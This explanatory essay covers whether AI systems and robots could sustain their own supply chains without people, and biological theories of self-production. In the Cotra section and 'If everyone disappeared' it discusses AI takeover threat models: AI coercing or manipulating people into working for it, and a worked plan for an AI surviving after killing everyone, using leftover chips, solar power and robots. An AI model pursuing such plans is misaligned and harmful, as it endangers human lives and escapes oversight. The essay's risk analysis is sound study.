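Human labour, like imports, can be hidden in a plant's supplies. Suppose a chip plant employs 3,000 people, and its suppliers employ another 12,000 to make its machines, chemicals and electricity. Replacing everyone in the plant with robots would remove only a fifth of the human labour behind its chips.

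A high automation percentage can also be misleading, because an industry that automates 99 per cent of its work and then grows a hundredfold employs as many people as before.

### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

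She draws her boundary around the whole world, where industry already has full material closure. The AI population lacks a replacement for the human workers, but it could do without much of today's industry because it would need no food, clothes or homes.

To meet Cotra's milestone, the AI systems would first have to maintain their power supply and data centres. They could then add copies for a while by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require new chips, and therefore quartz mines, wafer plants and fabs. Over the long run they would also have to invent ways to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect their equipment from solar storms.

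Whether AI could replace people also depends on what work they have already handed over. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if people were still running it when they died, there might be no robots on site to take over. Cotra thinks that AI companies, fabs and toolmakers would race to automate, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay this by no more than a couple of years. If some suppliers lagged behind, AI companies could try to do the suppliers' work themselves.

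Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. She chose this milestone because it bears on the risk of AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would doom themselves as well. But they might take control earlier by manipulating or coercing people into working for them, so she warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions.

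The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In a 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He bases this mainly on experience with earlier robots. Six years earlier, he watched small wheeled robots from the company Starship deliver lunches on a university campus, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

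Starship had to run its robots profitably on public pavements. A chip plant is more controlled and its output is worth far more, so automation could spread faster there. Starship's experience is a better guide to automating work on power lines and in small mines.

### A forecast from language models

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an even longer estimate, more than a century without human help. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT what AI and robots would need to survive without people. He combined its answers with his own knowledge to list 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, sensing and self-replication.

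He then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each one under four conditions: with people on hand, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

In four of five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased. For AI working alone on Earth, two runs put many of the technologies a century or more away. Two others put nearly all the technologies several decades to a century away, except for self-replication and ethical abilities. The fifth run, the second of two with Google's Gemini, reversed the order and gave AI alone in space the easiest task. Yamakawa suggests possible reasons, such as space's plentiful sunlight and stable environment.

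A simpler explanation is that the ratings are unreliable, since the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. At least one run also used a 2023 version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. Yamakawa warns against trusting such predictions too much. The list of technologies is more useful than the dates, because a system with 20 of the 21 could still fail without the last one.

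### Hands and repairs

AI is much further ahead in software than in physical work. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that better AI would therefore make existing robots far more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect the touch data they would need to learn from. Others reply that robots can use different senses, just as self-driving cars use laser and radar sensors as well as cameras.

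Lee concedes that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, though people might first have to fit machines with bigger knobs. Robot hands may also improve. Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* that the company's first humanoid has motors connected directly to each finger joint and uses precision methods from the hinges of Samsung's folding phones. A public demonstration in January could show how well the fingers grip, but it wouldn't show how long they last.

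Lee's other main objection is durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most businesses. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said this doesn't determine how easy the robots are to repair.

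The forecasters disagree less about growth than their forecasts suggest. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, the total made would reach about 10 million after 10 years, 100 million during the 14th year and a billion during the 17th. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The forecasters mainly disagree about when a good enough robot will exist and how many robots the system needs.

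Growth could also be slower than doubling. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines factory construction time and parts supply as possible limits.

Lee's argument about cost applies less to a world without people. Robots that cost more than human workers could still keep a power plant running, as long as they did more useful work than their own repairs required. But companies have little reason to buy such robots while people will do the job for less, so there might be too few robots if people disappeared.

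### Work in scattered places

Even if robots did nearly all the work, Lee expects the rest to need many people because it is spread over many places. His examples include mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of the work still needs that person to be in Chile.

Suppose that 100,000 mines, substations and other sites each need an hour of human work a day, at unpredictable times. The work itself would occupy only about 17,500 people working 40 hours a week. But if each site needs somebody on call around the clock, the sites would need about five people each, or 500,000 in all. Replacing them with robots would have the same problem, since a spare robot at every site would be idle most of the time.

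Remote control reduces the number of people who have to be on site. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a control centre in Perth, roughly 1,500 km away. But people at the mines still maintain the trucks. Electricity companies use drones to inspect power lines, but human crews replace damaged lines.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs. She points out that AI learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time, because developers trained it on a broad range of text. Robots trained on a broad range of physical tasks might similarly improve at many jobs at once. That would remove the need for a separate machine for every odd job, but somebody would still have to build the robots and get them to the sites.

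Construction also depends on local labour, and for now the AI boom is increasing demand for building tradespeople. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* warns that shortages of skilled workers near large AI projects could delay them and leave capital idle. In its high-growth scenario, the United States would have to expand apprenticeship programmes by at least 50 per cent by 2030.

### What people still do in a chip plant

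Chip plants are among the most automated factories. TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* (2026) quotes industry insiders as saying that automation has reached 90 per cent in wafer processing and 80 per cent in later stages such as packaging. People still replace worn parts and maintain the machines, and according to the Korean newspaper ETNews, they also supply parts and look after the building's facilities.

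A plant that is 90 per cent automated can't run at 90 per cent of its normal output without people. Suppose a chip plant has 1,000 machines, and each needs human attention once every 500 hours on average. Without people, about two machines would stop every hour at first, and half of the 1,000 would have stopped after two weeks. Production would probably end before then, because every wafer has to pass through many types of machine.

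Samsung's chip division has formed a team to bring robots into this work. The team will probably start with preventive maintenance, the regular servicing done to prevent breakdowns (Wang 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). The division plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in its plants in 2028.

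The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). GlobalFoundries already uses Spot, a four-legged robot from the same company. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that two Spots have patrolled the equipment floor beneath the chipmaker's Singapore fab since April. They have walked about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 per cent. The robots read gauges and find overheating pumps but don't replace the pumps.

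Lee doubted that chipmakers would gain much from removing the remaining workers, because they would save some wages but the machines might not run any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than existing plants can make, which puts pressure on chipmakers to build more plants. Collier pointed out that new plants in the United States have trouble finding trained staff. Robots could therefore be valuable for staffing new plants, even if they didn't make any individual plant faster.

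Events in 2026 support Cotra on this point. Samsung plans to turn its factories in South Korea and abroad into AI-run autonomous plants by 2030. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, connects Samsung's plan for its chip plants to a costly dispute over bonuses, which gives the company an incentive to automate that Lee had not considered. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that the three largest memory makers are cooperating on charging standards for mobile robots.

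These are still plans and trials, and they cover only the chip plants. Collier asked whether anyone had as much reason to automate the many suppliers further up the supply chain. A company that makes a few valves a year for one type of etcher may never recover the cost of a robot trained to make them. Cotra again answers that general-purpose robots would not need a separate development project for every small supplier.

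### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is not in any manual.

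Cotra replied that AI systems may already have learned these skills by then, because companies have good reason to train them on such valuable work. She added that they may become so good at learning that they can start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Making a chip takes up to six months, so trial and error is slow. At six months a batch, an AI that had to finish one batch before planning the next would get about two attempts a year. It could try many settings in parallel and test single steps within hours, but some faults appear only in finished chips.

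Learning from experienced workers while they are still there would be quicker. According to the Taiwanese news site TechNews, Samsung has built a platform that shares its production data with equipment and parts suppliers in real time, and hopes to develop it into an AI system for running plants. Such data can show that a technician changed a pressure setting and that the fault went away, but may not include the odd noise the technician noticed first.

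Human societies can also lose skills. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that this can happen in a small, isolated population because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and only a large population regularly produces a few who are better. Farrell (2010), who discusses their argument in *The Tasmania Effect*, notes that it seems to rest more on models than on direct evidence.

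AI has a clear advantage here because a copy of a trained model is as skilled as the original. Once one AI had learned to run an etcher, copies of it could run the same type of etcher at any plant.

### Measuring the dependence on people

Complete self-sufficiency is a demanding test, so Cotra also suggests asking how many people a given AI population needs and how skilled they must be. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that depended on only a thousand unskilled people, who wore cameras and earpieces and did what the AI told them. Lee thought an AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it, but that it would take tens of millions of people.

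The number of people still needed matters for the risk of takeover, because a few thousand people are much easier to coerce or recruit than tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions. She would like researchers to count the people at every stage of the supply chain, then repeat the count as automation spreads.

Another approach is to ask how much output would fall if people stopped working. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds:

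| Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, machines can still produce something |
| Parity | Removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output |

Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors greatly increase harvests but still need people to operate them. Chess is past supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down or make it play worse.

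Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole supply chain from mines to data centres. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in research and might reach parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could learn physical skills from much less data, and production would mostly have to wait for enough robots.

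Adequate production may not make a system self-sufficient, because the system also has to replace what wears out. Suppose an AI population runs on 100 million chips that each last five years, and its fabs make 40 million a year. If people disappeared and output fell by 90 per cent, the fabs would make 4 million a year, enough to sustain only 20 million chips. The AI population would shrink by four-fifths and then hold steady, if it could also maintain the fabs, power supply and robots at that level.

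### The smallest industrial society

People have made several estimates of how many human beings a modern economy needs. None is a detailed count.

| Estimate | Number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stross, lower bound | 100 million | The number of specialised jobs and the people needed to train for them |
| Stross, upper bound | About 1 billion | North America, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones |
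| Quiggin, from history | Under 1 billion | The population of the OECD countries before 1980 |
| Quiggin, from US trade | About 600 million | The US population plus its foreign suppliers and those who support them |
| Cotra | Tens of millions | A guess at how many people today's AI systems need |

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports the range that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave that year. He thought that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he points out that small fields need a constant supply of trainees. A field with 500 experts who each work for 25 years has to train 20 new ones a year, and it needs people to teach them.

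In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the Australian economist John Quiggin observes that in the late twentieth century the OECD countries made nearly everything a modern economy needed, except for some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. This shows that a billion people were enough for the technology of the time, but not that so many were necessary. It is also weak evidence of how many people it takes to make EUV scanners.

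All of the estimates except Cotra's count whole populations, including children, pensioners and people who work outside industry. If half of Quiggin's 600 million people work, and a quarter of those workers are in mining, manufacturing, energy, construction or transport, those sectors employ 75 million people, which is consistent with Cotra's guess.

The system also depends on many of the other 525 million people, who feed, house, teach and treat the workers. It would need fewer of them as robots replaced industrial workers. AI could also remove much of the need for training, since copying a model takes far less time than educating an engineer. The number of people an AI system needs could therefore fall faster than robots take over industrial jobs.

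### If everyone disappeared

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations that supply it and make the parts that keep those stations working. The group estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, and replacing one requires a global supply chain.

An AI might believe it could work out how to do all this on its own, but it couldn't be sure without trying. AI Impacts argues that such tests would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid. It could try to persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different countries. The argument also depends on the AI having long-term goals and therefore caring about surviving.

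One reader objected that the group had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and had missed obvious ways to reduce them. An AI would not have to rebuild the supply chain immediately if it could use what people left behind. It might start with a few robots and some chips powered by solar panels. The robots could collect more chips, panels and spare parts, and the AI could take years to learn how to make new ones.

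How well this would work depends on which equipment ran out first:

| Equipment | How long it might last without new supplies |
|---|---|
| Public electricity grid | Hours to weeks |
| GPUs in constant use | 5 to 7 years |
| Inverters and batteries | About 15 years |
| Solar panels | 30 years or more |
| Humanoid robots | Unknown; Beijing's target is more than 5 years |

The grid would be the most urgent problem, since most power stations need fuel and operators. To survive a grid failure, the AI would need a data centre that could run on its own solar panels and batteries. A site with 100,000 GPUs that used 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, would draw 150 megawatts. It would need about 600 megawatts of panels and 2.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, by the earlier estimate for a sunny place. Solar farms of that size exist, but few are wired to supply a data centre without the grid.

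Chips would be a smaller problem because there are so many of them. If they fail at random, the time until only a minimum number is left is:

time = average life × ln(starting number / minimum number)

If the AI starts with 10 million GPUs that last six years on average, and needs at least 100,000 to keep running, it could run for about 28 years. At the server failure rates IBM has seen, 2 to 5 per cent a month, it could run for between 7 and 19 years if nothing is repaired. If chips wear out at a similar age instead of failing at random, nearly all of those in constant use would have failed after about seven years. The AI could avoid this by switching most of them off and keeping them as spares.

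A small AI population would also need few new chips. Replacing 100,000 GPUs every six years would take about 16,700 a year. Suppose each wafer has 40 layers and yields 30 good processors, and the slow electron-beam writers described earlier take about four days per layer. Around 250 writers could then pattern all the processors, with more needed for memory. Human companies wouldn't make AI chips this way because it costs too much, but a surviving AI would have no competitors. The AI would still need the rest of the fab and its supplies.

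The robots are the weakest part of the plan. If they wore out after a month, as in the earlier example, a fleet of 20,000 humanoids could build only 4,000 replacements, and the AI would run out of working robots long before it ran out of chips. If each robot lasted 30,000 working hours, the fleet could in principle build 200,000, though repairs and other jobs would take up much of that time.

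## How much closure does a self-producing system need?

According to some theories of mind, only a system that produces and maintains itself can be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a leading proponent, argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, whose cells constantly regenerate their own components. An AI population that kept rebuilding its own robots, chips and power plants would resemble an organism in this respect. If such a theory is right, an artificial system might have to make many of its own inputs to be conscious. But organisms don't make everything they need, so the theory may not require full material closure.

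### What organisms import

People need 13 vitamins and nine amino acids that their bodies can't make, or can't make enough of. For a 70 kg adult, these add up to about 13 grams a day, less than 3 per cent of the dry weight of a typical diet. The vitamins make up little more than a tenth of a gram of that. Yet someone who gets no vitamin C usually develops scurvy within one to three months, while the body's stock of vitamin B12 can last for years.

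Freitas and Merkle point out that, unlike humans, most vertebrates make their own vitamin C. A dog therefore has slightly higher closure than a human, but people don't consider dogs more alive than humans.

Microbes vary much more in how much they make for themselves. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with only about 500 genes, takes in ready-made amino acids, fats and vitamins from its host. *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium, makes nearly everything it needs from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, using sunlight for energy. It does this with about 1,700 genes, only three or four times as many as *M. genitalium*. But it often depends on neighbouring microbes to remove hydrogen peroxide, which would otherwise poison it.

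*Prochlorococcus* belongs to the cyanobacteria, a group that needs little from its surroundings. Wordsworth and Cockell (2024) write in *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* that cyanobacteria in liquid can grow under air at a tenth of sea-level pressure if they have suitable nutrients, light and acidity. They also think that organisms could make the walls of their own habitats in space. They calculate that a habitat 10 metres in radius, with a wall containing a one-centimetre layer of a fairly gas-tight material, would take about 13,000 years to lose most of its gas.

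### The human body on the Moon

The NASA team included the human body in its graph of closure curves for comparison. The graph marks the extraction ratios for the lunar factory and the two industrial mixes, plus a fourth ratio, 107,527, which must belong to the body. At that ratio, making a 70 kg person would take about 7,500 tons of lunar soil.

That figure is probably far too high. The body is about 10 per cent hydrogen and 18 per cent carbon, and both are scarce in lunar soil. With the team's own soil data and 93 per cent recovery, they give:

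R for hydrogen = 0.10 / (0.93 × 0.0000548) ≈ 1,960

R for carbon = 0.18 / (0.93 × 0.000104) ≈ 1,860

Only a trace element could push the ratio much higher, and the most likely one is iodine, which makes up 2 parts per billion of the soil. The body contains roughly 0.2 parts per million of iodine, which gives a ratio of 107.527. The value on the graph is exactly a thousand times larger, so somebody probably misplaced the decimal point. Without that error, hydrogen would set the body's extraction ratio at about 2,000, lower than the ratio for the 84-element industrial mix.

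The body's curve still has a very different shape. The factory and the industrial mixes pass 90 per cent closure at a ratio of 14 or less. The body reaches only about 68 per cent at a ratio of 10, nearly all of it oxygen, and needs a ratio of about 1,200 to reach 90 per cent.

This shows only that lunar soil is a poor substrate for people, not that people are less self-producing than factories. On Earth, plants take carbon from the air and hydrogen from water, and people eat the plants.

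### Autopoiesis

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by how they are organized. An autopoietic, or self-making, system is a network of processes that produces components. Those components keep the network running and form the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together.

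Matter constantly flows through a self-producing system, which lasts only as long as its processes continue. A cell takes in sugar, gets rid of waste, breaks down old proteins and builds new ones, but its organization stays the same.

A car also runs on connected processes, but separate processes in factories make its parts. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves. An observer decides where an allopoietic machine begins and ends, whereas an autopoietic machine makes its own boundary.

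It is hard for a supply chain to pass the test of making its own boundary. Analysts choose the boundary used in every closure ratio for a site, company or country, and a customs border doesn't hold an economy together the way a membrane holds a cell together. NASA's lunar factory would come closer, since it would extend its own floor and roof as it grew, but its machines could work just as well with gaps between them.

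The theory is less strict about imported components. Maturana and Varela's original definition, which Freitas and Merkle set out as six criteria, allows some components that the system doesn't make, provided they are permanent and help to produce the others. A computer simulation in *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) includes a catalyst that nothing in the simulation makes. The catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, which join into a closed chain around it. The links decay, and the catalyst makes new ones that can repair the chain.

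By that standard, a self-making system could contain an imported machine that never wore out. Real machines wear out, so the system would eventually have to make or import a replacement.

### Feedstock and makers

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) thought that autopoiesis left too much unspecified, including which parts have to produce one another. They distinguished processes, which change or use up matter, from constraints, which guide a process but are unchanged when it ends. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out intact, while the molecule it breaks down is an input.

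Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and the cell has to replace it. Ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, make the new enzyme from a copy of its gene, and they too remain intact. The enzyme therefore depends on the ribosomes, which depend in turn on enzymes that help make their parts. A set of constraints that depend on one another in this way has closure, even though food and energy come from outside.

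In a factory, this is the difference between feedstock, which a process uses up, and makers, which carry out the process and can be reused. A cell imports sugar but makes its own enzymes. A fab that imports its scanners is importing makers, since each scanner can print many wafers.

A closure ratio by mass does not show this difference. A scanner weighs very little compared with the water, gases and silicon that pass through the fab over the scanner's working life. A fab that obtained all of those materials locally but imported every machine could have very high closure by mass and no closure in machines.

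Simple loops don't meet the standard either. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and its heat draws in fresh air, but it doesn't make a wick. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classes candles and tornadoes as systems whose processes sustain one another but whose constraints may not. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) gives the similar example of a car engine. Its cylinders direct the force of burning fuel onto the pistons, but none of that work builds cylinders.

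Some inputs are hard to classify. A quartz crucible shapes molten silicon, as a maker would, but usually lasts for only one use. Vitamin B1 is also hard to classify. The body turns it into a small molecule that sits inside several enzymes and helps them catalyze reactions, so people import parts of their makers, much as a country does when it builds its own grinding machines around imported bearings.

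Whether people count as self-producing depends on how strict the test is. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that a system is an organism only if it produces every part of itself that makes something. If that includes every working piece of an enzyme, people fail, because some of those pieces come from vitamins they can't make. Montévil and Mossio require mutual dependence among only some of a system's constraints, the parts that steer its processes without being used up by them. People easily meet that test. It is more plausible than Rosen's, since a definition of life that excludes people is too narrow.

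According to *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026), all three accounts describe closure as a fixed point. An engineer could look for one in a factory by listing the makers, then everything needed to make them. If every maker on the second list is also on the first, the factory has closure in makers.

### A network that feeds on ore and sand

Chemists have a more exact way to run this test. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, describes an autocatalytic set as a network of chemical reactions that catalyses and sustains itself. It starts from a food set, which Steel and Hordijk (2018), in *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks*, define as basic building blocks freely available from the environment. The network has to meet two conditions:

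1. Its own reactions can produce every ingredient it needs, starting from the food set.
2. Every reaction has a catalyst that is either a product of the network or in the food set.

The example in *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) has four food molecules, here called a, b, c and d, and two products, P and Q. Molecules a and b combine to form P, while c and d combine to form Q. Each product catalyses the other's formation, so neither can form quickly without the other, but a rare uncatalysed reaction can start the loop.

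A very simple factory can have the same structure, with machines as catalysts. Its food set is ore and sand.

| Step | Ingredients | Product | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ore | Steel | Furnace |
| 2 | Steel | Furnace | Robot |
| 3 | Sand | Chips | Scanner |
| 4 | Steel, chips | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Steel, chips | Scanner | Robot |

The five steps together form an autocatalytic set. Unlike the chemical network, it can't start by chance, because loose steel won't form a furnace on its own. Someone has to supply a seed with at least one of each machine.

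Now suppose the factory can't make scanners, so step 5 disappears. The standard test removes any step that lacks a maker or an ingredient, then checks the rest again. Step 3 is removed first because it has no scanner. Without chips, step 4 can't make robots. Without robots, step 2 can't make furnaces, and without furnaces, step 1 can't make steel, so no steps remain.

If scanners count as part of the food set, however, the other four steps pass. The formal definition allows this because catalysts can come from the food set, as *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) explains. Whether the factory has any closure therefore depends on whether the analyst treats scanners as food. A useful rule for factories would be to allow only raw matter and energy in the food set.

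The basic test also covers only qualitative closure, so it can show that the factory can make robots, but not whether it makes them faster than they break. Steel and Hordijk extended the theory to include reaction rates, which would help answer that second question. They describe the theory's use in economics as more speculative than in biochemistry.

### Viruses, symbionts and copies

Viruses import makers too. A virus has no ribosomes, so it uses those of the cell it infects. Many biologists don't count viruses as living, and autopoiesis excludes them, so they don't contradict the theory. But they do show that something can multiply rapidly with hardly any makers of its own if a host supplies them.

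Bacteria that can't live outside a host are a harder case. *Buchnera* lives inside the cells of aphids and makes amino acids that the insects' diet of plant sap lacks. It has lost the genes for making the main fats in its membranes, so it has to get those fats from the aphid. Strictly speaking, *Buchnera* doesn't produce its own boundary, yet biologists still consider it a living bacterium.

One reply is to treat the aphid and its bacteria as a single system. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that symbioses and ecosystems might have closure as wholes. A fab and the company that builds its scanners could likewise count as one system, since each needs the other's products. But the test is worthless if an analyst can keep widening the boundary until the system passes.

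Montévil and Mossio offer a way to limit this by drawing the boundary around constraints that depend on one another. For today's chip industry, that boundary would have to include toolmakers, power companies and the people who work for them, and would probably cover nearly the whole world economy. Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology very unlikely, and an economy that still relies on human workers is not a counterexample.

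Another objection is that a factory that copies itself may not maintain itself. Freitas and Zachary treat replication and repair as separate kinds of machine behaviour, and a design could have either without the other. A mule repairs its body for decades but usually can't reproduce. A factory could instead build a complete copy of itself every year but never repair anything. Each factory would fall apart after ten years, though its descendants would carry on.

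Even a factory that repaired itself would need to do so less constantly than a body does. An adult breaks down and rebuilds roughly 300 grams of protein a day, out of about 10 kg, while a robot can sit in a warehouse for a year and then start work. Montévil and Mossio observe that a computer's components don't disintegrate when somebody takes it apart, whereas an organism's parts depend on the whole for their existence.

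For theories of consciousness, whether a system maintains itself may matter more than its supply chain's closure ratio. A neuron constantly rebuilds itself while it works, whereas an AI chip stays the same until it fails and something else replaces it. The supply chain could make all of its own inputs even if neither the chip nor the AI running on it maintained itself. Material closure alone would therefore not satisfy a theory that requires the conscious system to maintain itself.

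### A supply chain at 95 per cent

None of these accounts sets a percentage of closure that a self-producing system has to reach. Two supply chains could both have 95 per cent closure by mass and get different results if, for example, one made all of its machines but imported salt for its chemical plants, while the other had its own salt but imported scanners.

| Account | Imports salt | Imports scanners |
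|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | Passes only if it also makes its own boundary | Fails, because the scanners wear out |
| Rosen's closure | Passes | Fails |
| Closure of constraints | Passes if its machines replace one another | May pass for a group of machines that replace one another, with the scanners outside the group |
| Autocatalytic set | Passes, with salt as food | Passes only if scanners count as food |

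The chain that imports salt does better on every measure, but if it has only a month's supply of salt, it might stop long before the other chain runs out of working scanners.

A yes-or-no verdict hides such differences. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which deals with organisms, recommends reporting a profile instead. The profile covers how much each constraint matters, whether the system regenerates it, how the system depends on outside help, and how well the system withstands disturbance. For the chain that imports scanners, the profile would record that chip production can't continue without them, that the chain can't make replacements, and how many more years the existing ones can work.
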